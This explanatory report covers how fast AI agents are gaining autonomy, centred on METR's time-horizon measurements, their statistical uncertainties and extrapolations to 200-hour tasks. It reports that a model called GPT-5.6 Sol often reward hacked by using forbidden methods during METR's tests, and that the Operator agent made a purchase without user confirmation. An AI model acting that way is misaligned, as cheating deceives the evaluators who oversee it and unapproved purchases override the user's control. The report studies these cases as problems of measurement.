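# Autonomous, multimodal and personalised AI: which capabilities are emerging and how fast

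## What is being claimed about autonomy, multimodality and personalisation

Autonomy, multimodality and personalisation are three properties that developers are trying to build into general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An autonomous system carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. A multimodal system takes in or produces several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. A personalised system adapts its behaviour to a user based on information it holds about them. Researchers long worked on these properties separately, but since about 2025 the largest AI companies have advertised them together in a single assistant that uses information about its user, processes images and sound from the user's surroundings, and carries out tasks without supervision.

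*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026 by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the fullest version of the claim. Zuckerberg writes that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on their health, finances, career and home. His own agent already monitors his sleep, watches him train and comments, plans recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients. This example combines all three properties: the agent has to understand video to comment on his training, know about his eight-year-old daughter to choose a recipe for her, and operate a shop's software to order the ingredients. A year earlier, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg had already described glasses as well suited to such a system, since they can register what the wearer sees and hears.

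Google and OpenAI describe much the same product. In May 2025, Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* said the company wanted to extend a multimodal model so that it could make plans. A year later, Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) announced Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps running after its user closes the laptop. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, promised that ChatGPT would become a "personal super-assistant" during 2026 and listed investments in images, video and speech. In September, OpenAI launched agents called dots. According to the Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, takes voice calls and learns its user's preferences.

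Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* that Meta talks about the home, while its rivals talk mostly about the office. Osmonbekov also quotes Sherry Turkle of MIT, who asks what the agent is doing in the kitchen "that a loving father couldn't do". Turkle objects to the aim itself, so her objection would stand even if the technology worked as intended.

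### Three claims that can be true separately

People can't test a statement like Zuckerberg's as a whole, but they can test the separate claims it contains. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a programming agent may work alone for hours with only text and have no information about its user. A companion chatbot may store a great deal about its user but never carry out a task.

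The claim about autonomy is that AI systems can finish longer and longer pieces of work without a person stepping in. The companies' favourite phrase, "24/7", is a weaker claim than it sounds, because an agent can run for years while doing only short jobs. For example, Google suggests using Spark to check credit card statements each month for hidden subscription fees. Google also suggests having it gather notes from emails and chats, write them up as documents and draft the email that starts a project. This is harder because a mistake in gathering the notes spoils every later step.

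The multimodal claim is more about understanding inputs than generating outputs. Google's Gemini Omni turns text, pictures and clips into polished video, but a system that can produce a convincing film of a kitchen may still be unable to follow what someone is doing in one. To understand an image, a system has to register correctly what it shows, which researchers call visual perception, and then reason about it. Errors at either step can lead to a wrong answer. A system can also answer correctly with hardly any perception if general knowledge is enough to guess the answer.

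Personalisation is the loosest of the three terms. It covers a tone of voice that suits the user, which is part of Simo's plan. It also covers AI that can remember "every detail of your entire life", an ambition that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described on a podcast in December 2025, as The Independent reported. Altman is describing memory, which is information that a system keeps from earlier sessions and makes available to the model in later ones. Most personalisation needs memory, but memory is not enough, since a system may store the fact that its user is vegetarian and still recommend a steakhouse.

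### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that produces text one piece at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, developers pre-train the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units whenever its output is wrong. They then refine the network for particular uses in post-training.

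Reinforcement learning is the post-training method that matters most for agents. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it lets a model practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking the work. It is also a reason to expect uneven progress, because a computer can check a sum instantly but has no comparable way to check whether a holiday suited the person who took it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear how far gains will carry over to fields where performance is hard to assess.

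A model on its own only produces output. To make an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a calendar. The model writes out an action, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. Companies sometimes call the scaffold a harness; Google says that Spark combines the Gemini 3.5 model with a harness named Antigravity. Because a better scaffold can improve the performance of an unchanged model, a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together.

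A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Once the best systems all score near the top, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, and they call it saturated. Scores that level off just under 100% are therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped, because they have almost no room left to rise. A high score can also be misleading if the questions were in the model's training data, because the model may be reproducing answers from that data. This problem is known as data contamination.

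### From one success to everyday use

Suppose a woman sends her assistant a screenshot of a friend's message, with the dates of a wedding and the name of a hotel, and asks it to book the trip. Months ago she told it that she won't take flights before 9 a.m. The assistant has to read the dates off the image, retrieve her preference, search for flights, fill in the forms and pay. The question of whether AI "can" do this has at least four answers.

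An AI system is capable of a task if it has done it once, which a good demonstration can establish. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds over repeated attempts and small variations of the task. For example, if a message gives the date as 03/04, an assistant may book for March on one attempt and April on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task.

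The difference between capability and reliability is partly arithmetic. If an agent gets such a booking right 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct booking in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99%, which is enough for someone filming a demonstration. The chance that all five are correct, as a customer with five trips to make would need, is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

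Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to make the idea measurable. They run each task several times, take the success rate p on that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. The result is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task is a coin toss. So two agents can share a benchmark score of 50% and sit at opposite ends of this scale: one solves the same half of the tasks every time, the other has an even chance on each. People can learn what not to ask of the consistent agent. (An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent too, so the number is only useful next to the success rate.)

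Consistency is one of four dimensions in their scheme. To measure robustness, they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request, the format of the dates or the response time of a tool, and divide the new success rate by the old one, capping the ratio at 1. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety, which they define narrowly as how bad the failures are, is kept out of the overall average because a rare disaster would barely change it. In one example directly relevant to the wedding trip, Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation, which would count as a success if only completion were measured.

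Companies decide whether to release an AI system, who can use it and how much it can do on its own. *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) lists travel arrangements among the jobs OpenAI says dots can handle. But *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on launch day that the company was rolling dots out gradually, to some paying tiers in eligible markets, so someone could read the announcement and have no way to get the product. Google planned to give Spark to trusted testers first and then to US subscribers of one paid plan. A released product may also do less on its own than its underlying model could. Google designed Spark, for example, to ask before it spends money or sends an email. AI companies also run some systems internally that outsiders can't examine, so the best product on sale may be less capable than the best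 system that exists.

People who have access to an agent may use it only partly or not at all. A user may never connect it to her email, or may let it compare flights and then book them herself. When Google announced its Spark agent, it said the Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users, but Spark was only about to reach testers, so that figure doesn't measure use of the agent. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". They want to know how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their example from 2025 is ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models, which fewer than 1% of users used on any given day almost a year after release.

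Simo, from the other side of the argument, accepts that models can do far more than most people experience day to day, but expects better products to close the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor expect habits, organisations and laws to change slowly however good the products get. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for what models can do, uplift studies (experiments that measure how much a tool helps people) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the stage when people have reorganised work around the technology. Much confusion about AI progress comes from using evidence about one stage to answer a question about another.

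### Why "how fast" needs a unit

A speed is a change in some quantity over time, and the three strands don't share a quantity.

Autonomy has the most convenient measure, which is the length of task an agent can finish. Researchers express this length as the working time a skilled person would need for the task. It has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling, and the doubling time measures how fast autonomy is increasing.

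Multimodal capability is usually reported as a benchmark score alongside the score of people who attempted the same questions. This human baseline gives the number a meaning, but percentages are an awkward measure of speed. A gain of ten points in the middle of the scale may reflect less progress than a gain of three near the top, where only the hardest questions remain. Once a benchmark is saturated, the measured speed falls to zero even if the systems are still improving. The scores can still show when a system first matched people on a given test.

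Personalisation has no agreed unit of measurement. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context into later chats, whether it follows preferences the user has stated, and whether it stays current, for example by treating a party planned for Saturday as past once Sunday comes. The company has compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions on these criteria, which are sensible but are still one company's tests of its own product. It also isn't obvious what the human baseline should be, for example a new secretary or a spouse. Counting how much a system has stored would be easy, but it wouldn't show how well the system personalises. So a statement that personalisation is advancing faster or slower than autonomy has no clear meaning at present.

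### Who makes the forecasts

Trend extrapolators extend a measured rate of change, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does when it projects what software agents could do by 2030 if improvement continues at its current pace. Expert panels collect their members' estimates of dates or probabilities and usually report the median. Forecasting tournaments ask many participants for probabilities on precisely worded questions and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Company leaders can see systems that nobody outside the company has tried, but they also have a commercial interest in promoting them.

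Sceptics are a more mixed group. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, doubts the product, arguing that personal assistants, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video to Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana, have managed a demo or two and then failed at nearly everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom many readers count as sceptics, reject the label. They accept that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly but expect the effects to take decades, so they could agree with a trend extrapolator's entire capability forecast and still disagree about what it means for most people's lives.

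## Measuring autonomy by the length of task an agent can finish

Much of the argument about how fast autonomy is growing concerns a single chart. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, plots the release date of each leading model against the length of task that an agent built on it can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced this measure because benchmark scores were rising rapidly but their real-world meaning remained unclear. If an agent scores 62% on a programming test, for example, a manager can't tell whether to give it a morning's work. METR instead reports the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which the agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%.

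### From a set of tasks to a single number

METR took its original tasks from RE-Bench, which contains machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks; and a set of 66 new tasks that people can finish quickly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has complete instructions and a result that a computer can check. Each also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each and finish in an hour. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

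METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one programmer needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, because it gives more weight to a very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality checks.

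None of these people know the project before they start, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who had maintained the same code for years would probably finish sooner.

To test the agents, METR's staff first try out each new model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Several reviewers check suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

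At this point METR has a human time and a success rate for every task. Agents tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, though not neatly, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(H / t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and H is the 50% horizon. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. The slope β sets how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. Fitting the curve means finding the values of H and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from 8 hours to 16. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this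 assumption fails for tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes.

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted chance of about 77% of finishing a 4-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)). The predicted chance is about 23% for a 64-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon, and 92% for a one-hour task.

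The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t puts the 80% horizon ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings below 16 hours, which is roughly 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon of this 16-hour agent would be just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

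A slope of 0.6 is close to what real models show. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, tdo (2025) relayed METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, implying a slope of about 0.56. Someone who could tolerate only one failure in five could therefore give GPT-5 tasks of about 25 minutes, rather than the two-hour tasks it completed half the time.

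### A measure of difficulty, not of running time

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and they measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go, and they look fewer things up. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon.

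Much of the 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon comes from differences between tasks that take people about the same time, rather than from an even chance of success on each task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That pattern would score at least two thirds on the consistency scale of Rabanser and colleagues.

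METR's time horizons apply to the kind of task it tests. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software may have a far shorter one in another field.

### From seven months to four

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, covered models going back to 2019 and showed that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) each year. For seven months that factor is about 3.3, so if an agent could do one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could do tasks of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

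METR tested other curves and found that a straight line and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a definite date, both fit the data much worse than an exponential. It also rejects an S-curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so if the data cover only that part, tiny changes in them can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

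The length of task that agents could finish grew quickly over the rest of 2025, by METR's estimates. On the original tasks, these were 56 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (an Anthropic model from early in the year), 94 for OpenAI's o3 and 138 for GPT-5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, was 289 minutes, but with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR could therefore no longer use these tasks to distinguish an agent that can do two-hour tasks from one that can do 21-hour tasks, a large difference in the workplace.

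METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 changed to 320 minutes. The upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which METR still called very wide. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had lengths measured by timing people, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

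The rate of growth changed as well. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, or about 4.3 months. For models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and had to carry over their old estimates. (METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

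The two trends are based on mostly the same models, and METR attributes the change in speed to new estimates for them, which fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks, or 4.7 doublings, and 61 times on the new ones, or 5.9 doublings. The two models are about 29 months apart, so these two points alone give a doubling time of 6.2 months on the old tasks and 4.9 months on the new ones. According to METR, the estimates changed because the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

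METR changed its testing software at the same time, moving from its own system to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On identical tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of that is noise, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better under the old system, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. METR judged the effect of the switch small compared with the effect of the new tasks.

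### When the agents outgrew the tasks

The repaired task suite was adequate for only a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because the suite had few very long tasks, and many of those relied on guesses instead of measurements.

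The formula shows why the interval is so lopsided. With a slope of 0.6, an agent should succeed at an 8-hour task about 41% of the time if its horizon is 5.3 hours, 59% if it is 12 hours and 86% if it is 66 hours. METR had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more to distinguish between these possibilities, and an agent often either always solves a given task or never does, so six attempts at it may add little more information than one. A few tasks that happen to suit the model can therefore change the estimate a lot. The estimate can move further up than down because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks that a weaker agent would fail, but hardly any long enough for a stronger one to fail. The interval for Opus 4.6 also overlaps with that for Opus 4.5, which ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12, so it would be rash to conclude from these two models alone that horizons had begun doubling every two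 months.

When agents can finish almost every task in a suite, the results also depend more on choices in the analysis. In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a standard technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

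In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It did not yet have horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and that warning mattered more than usual in mid-2026.

The remedy was longer tasks, as METR had known for some time. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But long tasks are expensive to time. A programmer can finish a dozen half-hour tasks in well under a week, and METR can pay several people to repeat each one. A 32-hour task takes up most of a week, and if the programmer gives up partway through, METR has paid for the time and has no completion time to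 average. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates the cost of a modest extension of the suite. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks.

### The November 2026 update

The longer tasks became available on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9, in the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post focuses on capabilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure".

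According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended work, including some that depends on judgement, where models did worse. Such tasks also take more effort to grade. A computer can score a program in seconds, but METR's own researchers had to grade the evaluations that models designed.

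Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, compared with 5 for the leading model at the start of the year. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates by people who know the field, rather than measurements of engineers doing the tasks.

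The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but press coverage by Newsroom America and Faisal puts it at every four, which would make 3.6 months look like a continuation of the earlier rate. Four months is close to METR's January 2026 estimate, which used only models released since 2023.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019, original suite | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
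| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold (4.8 to 10.6) |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10-fold (5.5 to 52) |

The new range is wide: with a doubling time of 4.9 months, horizons grow about fivefold in a year, and with one of 2.1 months, they grow more than fiftyfold. Both of the faster doubling times from January, 131 days and 89 days, fall inside this range, and the old estimate of seven months falls well outside it. The update is therefore good evidence that horizons have recently grown faster than they did over the whole period since 2019, but it isn't enough to tell whether growth is still speeding up.

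A rough check using the two ends of the series gives a similar result. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Going from there to 40 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or one every four and a half to five months over a little more than three and a half years. This is near the slow end of METR's range, though the check relies on only two models and mixes two suites.

The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, published on LessWrong early in 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer expand faster than the rest. The November figure is still tenfold, so any slowdown that has begun is too small to detect with METR's tasks.

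Errors in the estimated human times could affect the doubling time of the horizons as well as their length. If METR had overstated every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. However, the estimated times are concentrated among the longest tasks, which mostly affect the newest models. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons double ten times in three years. If the latest horizons are twice as long as they should be because experts overestimated how long people would need, only nine of those doublings happened, and the true doubling time is 4.0 months. This suggests that even a fairly large error in the latest horizons would change the doubling time only modestly.

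### Extending the line to 200-hour tasks

Kinniment and colleagues at METR have also extended the trend forward. Their naive extrapolation reaches 200-hour tasks, equivalent to five working weeks, in July 2027.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same date. For the horizon to grow fivefold, from 40 hours to 200, it has to double log₂ 5, or about 2.3, times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 8.4 months from 20 November 2026, which gives the end of July 2027. A doubling time of 2.1 months makes the date earlier, in the middle of April, and one of 4.9 months makes it later, at the start of November. This range spans only about six and a half months, despite the uncertain rate, because the target is little more than two doublings away. For a target ten doublings away, the same range of doubling times would give dates spanning more than two years.

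Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, agents would be able to finish 200-hour tasks by about the end of March 2028. Someone who thinks the recent acceleration is temporary would expect this eight months later than METR's extrapolation implies.

Because the 200-hour mark is so close, the date agents reach it depends at least as much on their present horizon as on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach 200 hours in December 2027 if the present horizon is 17 hours rather than 40, and in late March 2027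 if it is 92. That spread of almost nine months is wider than the one from the doubling time.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the date later still. If the 40-hour and 200-hour figures both refer to 50% success, an agent in July 2027 would still fail at half of its five-week projects. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon lags 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which happens to equal the gap between 40 and 200 hours. METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so on the same trend an agent would finish four out of five such projects about eight months later, in the spring of 2028.

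## What the task-length figure leaves out

METR gives an agent's horizon in hours and minutes, which suggests more precision than the data allow. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he couldn't tell whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Even a perfectly measured horizon would leave a manager unsure which jobs to hand over, because it is an average over many tasks at a success rate few employers would accept.

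### How uncertain the human times are

Every horizon depends on METR's figures for how long people need to complete each task. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. People typically made about four timed attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

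METR estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's times for the same task, and by comparing experts' guesses with times it measured later. In March 2026 it concluded that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of 4. So if an expert guesses that a task takes 8 hours, its true length could easily be 2 hours or 32 hours.

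Errors like these partly cancel out over many tasks, but not among the longest ones, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time came out too high. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Failed attempts bias the times in the other direction. When a programmer gives up after six hours, METR drops the attempt, although it suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. Kwa explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Multiplying the two corrections together makes them roughly cancel out, but that is a coincidence and no reason to trust the original figure.

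The 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks make the whole curve shallower. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could drop more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

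METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them.

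### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian also asked whether a doubling of the horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions:

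log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·θ

In this formula, p is the chance of success, α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects the result. METR's method in effect assumes that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task.

When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the line relating task length to difficulty, it was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average only slightly harder than one that takes 3. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 scores they calculated.

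The correction matters most for GPT-4-era systems, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. It moves some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight and bent lines give nearly the same horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted ability, α, instead of time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good graph of ability, but with somewhat misleading minutes on part of its vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

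Their data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. If the line has another flat stretch between 40 and 200 hours, agents could cross it after only a small gain in ability, while a steep stretch would delay them. METR assumes neither in projecting that agents will reach 200-hour tasks in July 2027.

### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the horizons

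An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, which helps to explain why ErnestScribbler found the doubling times much more robust than the horizons. An error at only one end of the trend changes the doubling time, but not by much, because it adds or removes only a few doublings. Kwa points out that the trend hardly depends on whether GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. If it was half a second, there are about 18 doublings between GPT-2 in early 2019 and a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, or one every 5.1 months. If it was three seconds, there are 15.6, or one every 6.0 months. The same sixfold error in the latest horizon would change the amount of work an agent can do from a week's to a day's.

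Errors that grow with task length can distort the trend more. ErnestScribbler suggests one that can't be tested without more data from METR. If the strongest programmers tended to get the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports. Kwa reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that consistent errors in the experts' guesses for the longer tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

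Even a well-established trend only describes the past. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### A model that broke the rules

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the task-length estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model reward hacked, or used methods that the tasks forbade. METR caught the model doing this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans was only a small part of the problem.

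| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

A run in which the agent cheats can be counted as a failure, counted as a success or left out, but none of these treatments is satisfactory. The run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. It had few of these to begin with: The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

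METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means METR can't also use the result as evidence for the trend.

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model's measured horizon may therefore change because someone rewrote the instructions, even if the model is no more capable.

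### From errors per step to hours per task

A simple model helps to explain both why horizons grow exponentially and why they shrink so much at higher success rates. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must go right, and the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of finishing the task is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step can complete 69 steps with 50% reliability, but only 22 with 80% reliability and one with 99%. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length to measure a real agent's 99% horizon.

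To find the longest task that an agent can finish with probability q, set P equal to q and solve for n:

n = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e

When the error rate per step is small, the 50% horizon is roughly inversely proportional to it, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate halves every six months, the horizon goes from 69 steps to 138, then 277, then 554. Over the same 18 months, accuracy on a single step rises from 99% to 99.875%. The same improvement would look like saturation on a benchmark of single steps and an eightfold increase on a chart of horizons.

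*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to connect horizons with the amount of computation used in training. Error rates tend to fall as a power of that amount, which developers have increased exponentially, so errors should fall exponentially over time and horizons should rise exponentially.

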